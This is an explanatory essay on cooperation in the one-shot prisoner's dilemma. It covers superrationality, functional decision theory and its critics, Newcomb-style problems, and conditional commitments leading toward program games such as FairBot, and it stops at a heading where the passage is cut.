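# Functional decision theory and FairBot: cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma between agents that can predict each other

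## The prisoner's dilemma, prediction and commitment

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they get early parole, and if both keep silent, they get token sentences. Keeping silent counts as cooperating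 with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) gives the simplest payoffs for the game. Each cell lists Row's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets one unit more by defecting whatever Column does, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for Column. Neither player has to know the other's payoffs or assume that the other is rational to reach this conclusion.

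A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Nor is any outcome with a single cooperator, who could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switched would drop from 1 to 0. It remains the only one when players can randomise. If Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row expects 2*q* from cooperating and 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* from defecting, so a player who cooperates with any positive probability would gain by always defecting.

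Players who expect to meet again can reward and punish each other, so cooperation can be an equilibrium if nobody knows which round will be the last. A one-shot game has no later rounds, so any reason to cooperate has to come from the single encounter.

### Playing against a twin

Now suppose the other player is an exact replica of you, who will reason as you do and therefore act as you do. Two standard rules of choice lead to different acts in this case. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome.

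CDT recommends defecting even against a replica. Your choice has no effect on your twin's, so the probability that your twin cooperates is some fixed *q* whether you cooperate or defect, and defecting is worth one unit more. An evidential reasoner uses a different probability for each act. If the twin matches your choice nine times in ten, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth more when the chance of a match exceeds three in four. The blog post *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma*, by Technically Exists, describes the evidential question as whether it would be good news to learn that you had taken the act.

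The dispute is old and still unresolved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports committed defenders on each side. Functional decision theory, a more recent rule, also favours cooperating with the twin, though not because cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate.

### Superrationality

Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist and game theorist, put forward the argument from likeness in 1966, before most of this terminology existed. Howard restates it as follows. Both players are fully rational, and each knows that the other is. They face the same problem, so they will reach the same answer, as two good students do when given the same sum. The only possible outcomes are therefore mutual cooperation, worth 2, and mutual defection, worth 1, so a rational player should cooperate. Rapoport did not press the argument, and he later backed a different solution.

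In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in a later collection (Hofstadter 1985, *Sanity and Survival*), Douglas Hofstadter called reasoners "superrational" if they are rational, count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on it, and so on without end. He compared them to two children who, without communicating, both work out that 507 divided by 13 is 39. He argued that if reasoning alone determines what to do in the dilemma, every player will reach the same choice, so each need only ask which choice is better when everyone makes it.

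Hofstadter applied this reasoning to a case that looks much harder for it, in which the other players have already answered and their answers lie on the table in sealed envelopes. He thought that defecting would still not be safe. Someone who corrects a division error, changing 49 to 39, does not suppose that the figures in the other envelopes have changed, but does revise their belief about what those figures were all along. Likewise, a player whose reasoning ends in cooperation should conclude that the same reasoning has already led the others to cooperate. On this view, the player has good grounds for a belief about the others' choices, even though those choices have already been made and nobody has seen them.

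Hofstadter also tried this out by writing to twenty friends and asking each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as a single move against all nineteen others. The payoffs were in dollars and differed from those above: 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Everyone would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen friends defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. Some cooperated for reasons Hofstadter considered irrelevant. One did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, which suggests that his real payoffs differed from those in the letter.

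Twenty acquaintances are a poor test of what ideal reasoners would do, but the result does show how little a player can infer about the others' choices from their general intelligence. Other people cooperate more often than Hofstadter's friends did. In *Why do people cooperate?*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (2006) reports that somewhat more than half of laboratory subjects cooperate the first time they play, which he attributes to social norms carried over from repeated dealings in ordinary life. He argues that most of them drift towards defection as they practise against new opponents.

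Binmore also criticizes the argument itself. In his review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, a book by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, he calls Rapoport's reasoning the "Symmetry Fallacy". He repeats the complaint in *Why all the fuss?* (Binmore 2015), recalling that when his mother asked what would happen if everybody behaved like that, he silently replied, "I am not everybody; I am just me."

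The argument for superrational cooperation has a gap. Even if two rational players must reach the same answer, that answer could be to defect. To conclude that they should cooperate, a player has to treat the shared answer as still open and their own deliberation as settling it for both. Much of the disagreement is about what a player should hold fixed when asking "what if I cooperated?". A follower of CDT holds the other player's act fixed, while a superrational player holds fixed the fact that the two acts agree.

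Superrationality also has a narrower limitation, which its proponents accept, in that the reasoning requires both players to be in the same position. Tohmé and Viglizzo's *Superrational types* (2018) shows that superrational solutions exist for symmetric games, and that the analysis works only for those games. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends the idea to games without symmetry, but it has to replace the assumption that the players are alike with an assumption about prediction.

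### How one player can predict another

Players can predict each other most easily when they reason alike. A player who knows that the other reasons by the same procedure can infer the other's choice from their own, without knowing anything else about the other player. This method doesn't help with a player who reasons differently.

Simulation is more general. If the other player is a computer program whose code is available, a player can run it, give it their own code as the opponent's, and see what it chooses. This works well when only one player does it. If both do, the first program runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on without either ever choosing. Howard considered having a program simulate its opponent for a set number of steps and defect if no answer has appeared by then. This produces a hierarchy of programs that has no top, in which each program can predict the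 ones below it.

The remaining method is to reason about the code without running it. For example, a program might compare its opponent's text with its own, cooperate if the two are identical and defect otherwise. An opponent whose text differs can prove in one step that this program will defect, however long the program would take to run. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes players that choose by searching for such proofs about each other. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

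Being able to predict the other player is not in itself a reason to cooperate. Hofstadter's friend Scott Buresh used his own mind as a simulation of everyone else's. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, inferred that six or seven people would cooperate, and calculated that he should defect against such a group. His forecast was almost exactly right, but it made no difference to the calculation because, as Hofstadter remarks, defection wins against any number of cooperators if one assumes their choices are independent of one's own.

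A player can do better by cooperating when the other player's act depends on a prediction of theirs. Howard imagines a program on a fast computer that works out what a slower opponent will do and then does the same. A slow program that cooperates against it gets 2, and one that defects gets 1. Defection still dominates in the payoff table, but the two outcomes in which the players act differently can no longer occur.

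### Why prediction needs commitment

The fast program also has an incentive to defect, because once it has predicted that the slow one will cooperate, it would get 3 by defecting. Only its rule prevents this, and people find it hard to bind themselves to such rules.

David Hume described the difficulty in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each could help the other with the harvest. But the farmer whose corn ripens second sees that his neighbour, once helped, will have no reason to help him back, so he stays at home, and both lose part of their crop. In the payoffs above, the player who moves second gets 3 by defecting against a partner who cooperated and only 2 by cooperating. The first player foresees this and defects, expecting 1 instead of the 0 he would get by cooperating. Moving in turn therefore doesn't help either player, even though the second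 can see what the first did.

It would help if the second mover were bound in advance, and known to be bound, to copy whatever the first mover does. The first mover would then get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do in each situation the agent may face. A conditional commitment is a binding policy to cooperate only if the other player meets a stated condition. Here the second mover gains by giving up the freedom to take 3, because otherwise the first mover would not cooperate.

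When both players condition on each other's acts, their rules may not determine an outcome. If each adopts the rule "do what the other does", then mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of acts satisfies both. Nigel Howard, whose solution Rapoport came to prefer, avoided this by arranging the conditions in levels. One player picks a response to each possible act, the other picks a response to each of those responses, and at that level there is an equilibrium in which both players get 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this applies to people. A move in such a game amounts to forming an intention that the other player can observe, and it is unclear why anyone should expect a player to keep that intention once dropping it would benefit them.

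A computer program is free of that doubt, because its code determines what it will do. *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore, 1987) treated players as idealised computers that could begin a game by exchanging their Gödel numbers, which are whole numbers that each encode a program's complete text. Each player can then examine the program that will make the other's choice, so a policy in the code is both visible and binding. Others later developed this idea into program games, in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code.

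Binmore did not mean it as a route to cooperation. In the passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he objects that a rational player must be ready for opponents who reason differently, and should be able to exploit those who play badly. They add that his own analysis rejects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. He just as firmly rejects the idea that people can read one another's dispositions without exchanging code, which he calls the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and observes that any newspaper carries stories of successful deceit. His objection seems right about faces and promises, but it has less force against players who can inspect each other's code, provided that the code they see is the code that will run.

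### Two meanings of "prove"

The word "prove" has two senses in this subject that are easy to confuse. In everyday use, proving that one did something means producing evidence of it, such as a receipt, a recording or a witness. Such evidence can be stronger or weaker, it can be forged or lost, and it concerns a particular event that might not have happened.

Barasz and colleagues use "proof" as logicians do, to mean a finite chain of steps, each following by fixed rules from stated axioms. Here the conclusion is that a particular program returns "cooperate" when given a particular opponent's code. If the axioms are sound, that conclusion is certain, even if the program has never been run.

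Neither kind of proof can replace the other. Suppose a player claims to have cooperated yesterday with someone who has since left. The player's code may show what it would do in such a meeting, but not that the meeting took place. A recording could confirm the meeting, but it wouldn't establish what the player will do today against a different opponent. The proof of cooperation that FairBot requires is a derivation from code, so having no records of the past doesn't prevent FairBot from finding one.

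Discussions of cooperation often assume that an earlier action cannot support cooperation now if nobody can verify it. On that assumption, a player who has already cooperated or made a binding commitment, but has no evidence of it, is in no better position than one who did neither.

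## How functional decision theory chooses against an agent that predicts it

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives a player a reason to cooperate with a twin, even with no record of what the twin has done and no promise to rely on. Under FDT, you should choose the output of your decision procedure that leads to the best result, counting its effects everywhere that something runs or models the procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* as a replacement for both causal and evidential decision theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020) later argued for it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

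### The rule, step by step

Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a decision procedure, a fixed function that takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. An agent's twin runs the same function, and a good predictor uses a model of it. Two events are subjunctively dependent if both depend on the output of the same decision procedure, whether or not they are causally linked.

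Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet someone who reads one display knows what the other shows. If a scribe copies down the display of a calculator in Paris, what the scribe writes also depends on the sum, but through ordinary cause and effect, so causal dependence is a special case of this wider kind of dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

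A follower of FDT makes a choice in four steps:

1. Identify the decision procedure in use and the information it is working from.
2. For each available act, suppose that the procedure returns that act.
3. Carry the supposed output to every place where something runs or models the procedure, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Work out the expected utility in each case, and take the act with the highest.

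A follower of CDT supposes only that she performs the act, and changes only what the act would cause. The two formulas are:

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Here *P* stands for the agent's probabilities, *G* for a graph of what depends on what, *x* for what the agent has observed and E(*V*) for expected utility. Computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator sets one variable to a value and updates only the variables downstream of it in the graph. CDT uses it to set the physical act, while FDT sets the output of the procedure, from which arrows run to the act and to any copies and predictions. FDT appears inside its own formula, but this causes no problem because the agent needs only a name for the output, not advance knowledge of what it will be.

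### Copies, and players who may be copies

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the twin dilemma, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The twins choose in separate rooms and know that they reason in the same way. If both follow causal decision theory (CDT), they both defect and get $1,000 each.

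A follower of FDT first supposes that her decision procedure returns "cooperate". Her twin runs the same procedure, so both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she supposes that it returns "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates. She ignores the two outcomes in which the twins act differently, because the same procedure must give both of them the same answer. Hofstadter's argument for superrational cooperation needed a reason to treat that shared answer as still open, and to think that one player's deliberation settles it for both. FDT provides that reason by treating the procedure's shared output as what the agent chooses.

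Players are seldom certain that they face a copy. Take the payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0 and suppose that the other player runs your procedure with probability *r*. Otherwise the other player is someone who cooperates with a fixed probability *q*, whatever your procedure returns. If you cooperate, a copy also cooperates and you get 2, while anyone else gives you 2 with probability *q* and 0 the rest of the time. If you defect, a copy also defects and you get 1, while anyone else gives you 3 with probability *q* and 1 the rest of the time. The expected payoffs are:

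Cooperate: 2*r* + (1 − *r*) × 2*q*

Defect: *r* + (1 − *r*) × (1 + 2*q*)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *r* − (1 − *r*), or 2*r* − 1, which is positive exactly when *r* is greater than 1/2. The difference doesn't depend on *q*, because cooperating gains you one unit against a copy (2 instead of 1) and loses you one unit against anyone else, whether that player cooperates (2 instead of 3) or defects (0 instead of 1). For example, if *r* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting is worth 1.4.

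The threshold of one half is specific to these payoffs. In the million-dollar version, cooperating gains $999,000 against a copy and loses $1,000 against anyone else, so it has the higher expected payoff whenever *r* exceeds one in a thousand.

If *r* is zero, FDT recommends defecting for every value of *q*, even against someone certain to cooperate. The other player would act the same way whatever your procedure returned, so cooperating just lowers your payoff by one unit. An FDT agent is therefore no more cooperative than a CDT agent towards strangers, or towards simple programs that always cooperate.

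A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) does not treat another player's act as depending on her decision merely because the two correlate. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential reasoner abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes because the output of her decision procedure does not affect whether she has it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the example is contrived, since it requires people who don't know their own desires. It does, however, distinguish FDT from evidential decision theory, which also recommends cooperating with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma.

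### Predictors that are not copies

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) reasons that the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

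The predictor doesn't have to resemble you. Yudkowsky and Soares allow her to use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, as long as her result varies with what your procedure would return. In step three, you work out her prediction from the supposed output. If your procedure returns "one box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and you expect $990,000. If it returns "both boxes", the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, and you expect $11,000, made up of $10,000 from the opaque box and the certain $1,000. You take one box because its expected payoff is higher.

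The prediction and the act agree because both depend on the same function, which gives the same output whenever it is computed, so no signal has to travel from the present to the past. As with Hofstadter's sealed envelopes, an unseen past act can support a choice now if you know that whoever performed it was responding to an accurate model of you.

An opponent in the prisoner's dilemma can also be a predictor. If she predicts your act and then does what she predicted, you should cooperate when she is right more than three times in four, the same threshold as for an evidential reasoner facing a twin. This agrees with the result for uncertain copies, since a player who runs your procedure half the time and tosses a fair coin the other half matches your act three times in four.

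Someone confident of being a one-boxer, and so confident that the box is full, should still take only that box. To consider taking both, she has to suppose that her procedure returns "both boxes", and in that case the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty.

### Choosing acts and choosing policies

Hume's second farmer has a harder problem than a twin does, because he already knows that his neighbour has helped him. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same difficulty in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that you will leave the $1,000 in the first box behind when you see both boxes full. Suppose you see that both are full. CDT and evidential decision theory now both recommend taking both boxes, since you can see that this gives you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

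FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even when you see that both boxes are full. It treats an observation as an input to your decision procedure and compares the outputs the procedure could return for the input "both boxes full". The comparison includes the cases in which you would have seen something else. If the procedure returns "one box" on that input, you expect about $990,000, because the predictor nearly always fills the box. If it returns "both boxes", you expect about $11,000, because she nearly always leaves it empty.

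Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move. Suppose the first player predicts with accuracy *p* whether the second would return cooperation, and cooperates only if she predicts that the second would. Suppose also that the second player always defects against a defector. A second player who would return cooperation has an expected payoff of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. One who would exploit it has an expected payoff of *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*. Returning cooperation is better when *p* exceeds two thirds. A second player who follows FDT acts on this comparison as if she had committed to it beforehand, even after she sees the first player cooperate and could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting.

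Yudkowsky and Soares's formula chooses an act for the observation the agent has made. In a footnote, they say they prefer a version that compares whole policies. The two versions agree on their examples but can differ when several copies of an agent see different things. For example, suppose two copies are in rooms marked 1 and 2, and both win a prize if one presses a red button and the other a blue one. A copy choosing only for room 1 has to guess what the procedure returns in room 2. If it chooses a policy instead, it can select "red in room 1, blue in room 2". The other copy will select the same policy, so the two will press different buttons.

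### When do two systems run the same procedure?

Step three assumes that you can tell which systems run or model your procedure, but there is no agreed test for this. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The foreign calculator might compute a different function, or it might compute the same function for users who read the signs the other way round. Its physical workings don't seem to settle which. If this sort of difference could determine whether another player counts as a copy, the advice to cooperate would depend on a convention of notation.

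The newsletter essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues this point further using near-copies, such as a brother who reasons somewhat as you do. It claims that there is no fact of the matter about whether his procedure would have returned something else if yours had, and that the same is true of any predictor in Newcomb's problem that isn't running an exact simulation.

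Defenders can reply that FDT only needs the supposed output of one system to determine, or at least give information about, the output of the other, so the two need not be identical. The foreign calculator meets this condition, since anyone who knows our answer can get its answer by flipping the sign. Two programs written in different languages also meet it if someone can prove that translating one into the other preserves behaviour.

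This is a good answer for calculators and programs. It is much weaker for brothers, and for most pairs of human players the *r* in the calculation above would be a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula takes the graph *G* as given, and they say that working out how to build such a graph from observation is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Pearl has explained how experiments reveal causal arrows, but nobody has yet given a comparable account for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

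### Supposing something impossible

Suppose your procedure in fact returns "cooperate". Given its inputs, it could not have returned anything else, any more than 6288 + 1048 could equal 3159. Yet step two has you suppose that it returns "defect" and ask what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They consider asking instead what would happen if you used a different procedure, but this does not help because the predictor has modelled your actual procedure, and you would still need to suppose that her model gave a different answer.

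The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, later published his criticisms on his blog. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says the difficulty may be fatal, because anything follows from a false supposition in mathematics. If FDT in fact recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two implies that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars. It is also unclear whether the agent's probabilities would stay coherent under this supposition, since she would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while accepting something they refute. Schwarz also asks which of the procedure's other outputs should stay fixed. If none do, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

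Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from an unproved claim, even though either the claim or its negation must be impossible. Someone still deliberating is in a similar position, because she has not yet worked out what her decision procedure returns. They add that people often notice when others are predicting them and take it into account. Their reply shows that such reasoning can be useful while the answer is unknown, but they give no rules for doing it. FairBot avoids the problem by searching for a proof of what its opponent does.

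They also make the same charge against CDT. A follower of CDT who has just taken both boxes will say that if she had taken only one, she would have left with nothing. If the predictor is infallible, she is imagining an impossible situation in which it made a mistake. Schwarz denies that CDT requires this. He says that when he considers taking one box, he is considering an ordinary possible situation in which his decision function returns that act.

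### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case called Bomb, in which FDT recommends taking a box that you can see contains a live bomb. You face two open boxes. Left contains the bomb, which will kill you painfully if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. Long ago, a predictor put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right on seeing it there. In the version in the forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, she errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and you are the last person in the universe, so your choice cannot affect your reputation or any later dealings.

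The calculation is like the one for transparent boxes. If your procedure returns "Right" on seeing a bomb, you almost certainly see one and pay $100. If it returns "Left", you almost certainly see no bomb and pay nothing, with one chance in a trillion trillion of a terrible death. "Left" has the higher expected utility unless you value avoiding that death at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks it is absurd to choose "Left" when you can already see the bomb.

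His objection rests on a principle of guaranteed payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the best outcome when you know exactly what each act will lead to. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies to him directly and discusses Bomb as his example of FDT violating this principle. Supporters of FDT reject the principle in such cases. They judge a procedure by its expected outcome before the agent observes whether there is a bomb. By that standard, a rule of taking Left saves $100 in all but the extremely rare cases where someone sees a bomb, takes Left and dies. Some add that if the predictor works by simulating you, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation, and a simulation that takes Left keeps the bomb out of the real box. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* attributes many such objections to not taking seriously the stipulation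 that the predictor's act depends on the agent's procedure.

None of this makes choosing the bomb easier to imagine, but the case is not an objection to cooperating with a twin. A player in the twin dilemma has not observed what her twin does, so cooperating doesn't require her to set aside an observation. Someone could therefore accept FDT's verdict there and still take the guaranteed payoff in Bomb. But they would also have to reject FDT's verdict that a second mover should cooperate after seeing the first player cooperate, since she too passes up a certain gain.

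### Does the theory change the question?

Schwarz objects that FDT evaluates the wrong hypothetical situations. CDT compares what would happen if you took each available action, while FDT compares what would happen if FDT recommended each one. Suppose you can see that the second transparent box is empty. In ordinary English, if you took only that box, you would get an empty box. Or suppose that a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. FDT can recommend refusing because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so not being blackmailed isn't one of your options.

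Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for asking FDT's question is that people who ask it end up better off. In one of their examples, taken from an old story, Death predicts people perfectly and tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The man can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and Death will be waiting wherever he goes. A follower of FDT stays and saves the money. A follower of CDT treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he prefers to flee as soon as he expects to stay, and prefers to stay as soon as he expects to flee. If someone then offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that would give him an even chance of escaping, he turns it down because he calculates that he already has at least an even chance.

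Schwarz questions what "better off" means here. He points out that anyone facing two full transparent boxes gets more by taking both, and that followers of FDT do better overall only because they find themselves in good situations more often. He grants that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime should count this, but even the engineer would avoid FDT in a world where somebody punishes agents for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They admit that they can't define this precisely. For example, a game could punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT follower. The outcome would depend only on behaviour, but that follower would always lose. Schwarz adds that a defender of CDT could call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since the outcome also depends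 on the contents of a box that the agent does not control.

Schwarz offers a case of his own, Procreation. Having children would make you miserable, but you would rather exist in misery than not exist. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them, and you lead a worse life than a follower of CDT would. A commenter on the post objects that if father and child are certain to choose alike, the story implies an endless regress of ancestors and contradicts itself. The commenter also argues that with infallible predictors, the situations in which CDT does better never arise. Schwarz answers that he had in mind fallible predictors and agents who are similar but not certain to choose alike. He accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population,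 but he doesn't accept that this average is the right test of a decision theory. His own test looks at results within each decision problem, however it arose, and he says he cannot prove that it is better.

Schwarz also suggests getting twins to cooperate by having them care about each other. If each values the other's payoff as much as their own, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 3. Cooperating is then better whatever the other does, so CDT recommends it. This may well be how evolution produced cooperative people. But the game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and two selfish twins who follow CDT still get 1 each.

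### How the prediction comes about

Two papers from 2026 approach Newcomb's problem by asking how the predictor makes her predictions. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Radford Neal (2026), distinguishes two methods. In one, the predictor sorts people into categories, such as by education or church membership, and guesses your choice from how others in your category have chosen. People could build such a predictor today, and it could be accurate enough for evidential and causal decision theory to recommend different choices. Neal concludes that you should take both boxes in this case, because your choice doesn't affect which category you are in or what others in it chose.

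Neal argues that a predictor would have to simulate your thoughts in detail to be right nearly every time. If such a simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the original. Half the time you are the original, and taking one box loses $1,000. The other half you are the simulation, and taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. The average gain is $499,500, provided that the simulation cares what happens to the original. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in both cases, and that FDT adds nothing when the prediction comes from a conscious simulation.

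He is equally critical of FDT when the predictor relies on categories. If FDT recommends taking both boxes in that case, its followers do no better than followers of CDT. If it recommends taking one, the recommendation relies on the assumption that earlier participants would also have chosen differently, which he finds extravagant. The first reading seems more natural, since a list of categories doesn't model the agent's decision procedure. On that reading, FDT and CDT agree about such predictors, and FDT's advantage is limited to the cases its proponents had in mind.

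Neal recommends defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. His players, Alice and Sue, are embezzlers drawn from the same population, with the payoffs of the million-dollar twin dilemma. If members of that population meet in random pairs, those who cooperate get $1,000 less on average than those who defect. This argument is sound for people who merely resemble each other, and a follower of FDT playing against Sue would also defect if she were sure that Sue did not share her decision procedure. But with these payoffs, she would cooperate if the chance that Sue shared it were even slightly more than one in a thousand.

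Neal's argument about simulations also applies to an opponent who simulates you and copies what the simulation does. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating loses you 1 unit if you are the original and gains the original 2 if you are the simulation. That is an average gain of half a unit, so CDT recommends cooperating. The argument does not apply to twins, because both are real players who care only about themselves, and whichever one you are, defecting causes you to get one unit more. CDT and FDT therefore still disagree about twins. Neal notes that a predictor could copy an artificial intelligence running on a digital computer exactly, and so predict it perfectly in a controlled environment, but he leaves open whether the right decision for such an agent is the same as for a human.

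Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policy-maker who could have everyone follow the same decision theory and wants the highest average payoff. He models Newcomb's problem with causal equations in which a person's decision theory affects the prediction. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "both boxes" prediction rises when people follow CDT instead of evidential decision theory. CDT does better exactly when Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, evidential decision theory does better when Δ exceeds one in a thousand.

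Sjölander compares evidential decision theory, causal decision theory and a variant of his own. He does not assess FDT by name, but he shows that if the predictor treats theories alike whenever they recommend the same act, every theory that has everyone take one box does as well as the evidential one. That includes FDT wherever it recommends one box. His model represents the link between procedure and prediction as an ordinary causal arrow, so he does not need to suppose anything impossible. He uses it to answer the engineer's question, which Schwarz accepts as reasonable, but leaves open whether a person already facing the boxes should act on the answer. His agents act independently of one another, and he leaves interactions such as the prisoner's dilemma to future research.

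## Submitting a program as a commitment

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) defects against her twin because nothing she does in her room affects what he does in his. But CDT can recommend that she bind herself before the game starts if the other player will see the commitment and respond to it, because her choice then affects his. People often bind themselves by signing contracts. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, pointed out that the right to be sued is valuable because nobody wants to lend to someone who can walk away from the debt.

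The terms of the commitment matter. If she commits to cooperate whatever happens, the other player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so he defects and she gets 0, less than the 1 she would have got with no commitment. If she commits to cooperate only if he does, then in effect he moves first and she has to copy him, so he cooperates even if he is selfish and follows CDT. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, trace this idea back at least to a 1956 essay in which Schelling wrote that a player "must commit himself to a conditional choice".

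*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example with two charitable funds that each have $10,000 left to spend. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, whoever pays for it. Each also values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar. Assuming neither cares about the other's streets, each gets 40,000 units if both pay for climate work and 30,000 if both clean streets. If only one pays for climate work, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. Subtracting 20,000 from each figure and dividing by 10,000 gives payoffs, from highest to lowest, of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A fund that simply pledges its money to climate work gives the other no reason to do the same, but a fund that offers to donate only if the other also donates does.

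### When both promises are conditional

A conditional promise works well when the other player just picks an act, but less well when he makes the same promise in return, because each player's act then depends on the other's.

Bastianello and Ismail define a conditional strategy as a function from the other player's acts to one's own. A pair of acts is consistent with two such strategies if each player's act is the one their strategy assigns to the other's act. If both players promise "I will if you will, and otherwise I won't," each commits to doing what the other does, so mutual defection is consistent with their promises, as is mutual cooperation. The promises protect both players from exploitation but don't ensure that anyone cooperates.

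Other conditions allow more outcomes, or none. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, call an outcome coherent if the condition in each player's strategy justifies that player's act. They show that a pair of strategies in the prisoner's dilemma can have any number of coherent outcomes from zero to four. If one player will cooperate if and only if she herself defects, no outcome is coherent. If each player will cooperate if and only if he himself cooperates, all four are.

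A third party could determine the outcome. In Bastianello and Ismail's model, if one outcome consistent with the players' promises is at least as good for everyone as all the other consistent outcomes, the players get it. Otherwise, everyone gets the worst payoff in the game. Two players who both promise "I will if you will" then get 2 each, though the third party's rule selects cooperation here, not the promises themselves. Neither player can gain by changing strategy. Switching to unconditional defection brings 1, and promising to do the opposite of the other player brings 0 because it leaves no consistent outcome.

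Players can avoid the circularity by making their commitments depend on something already fixed when they act, such as the text of the other player's commitment.

### The program game

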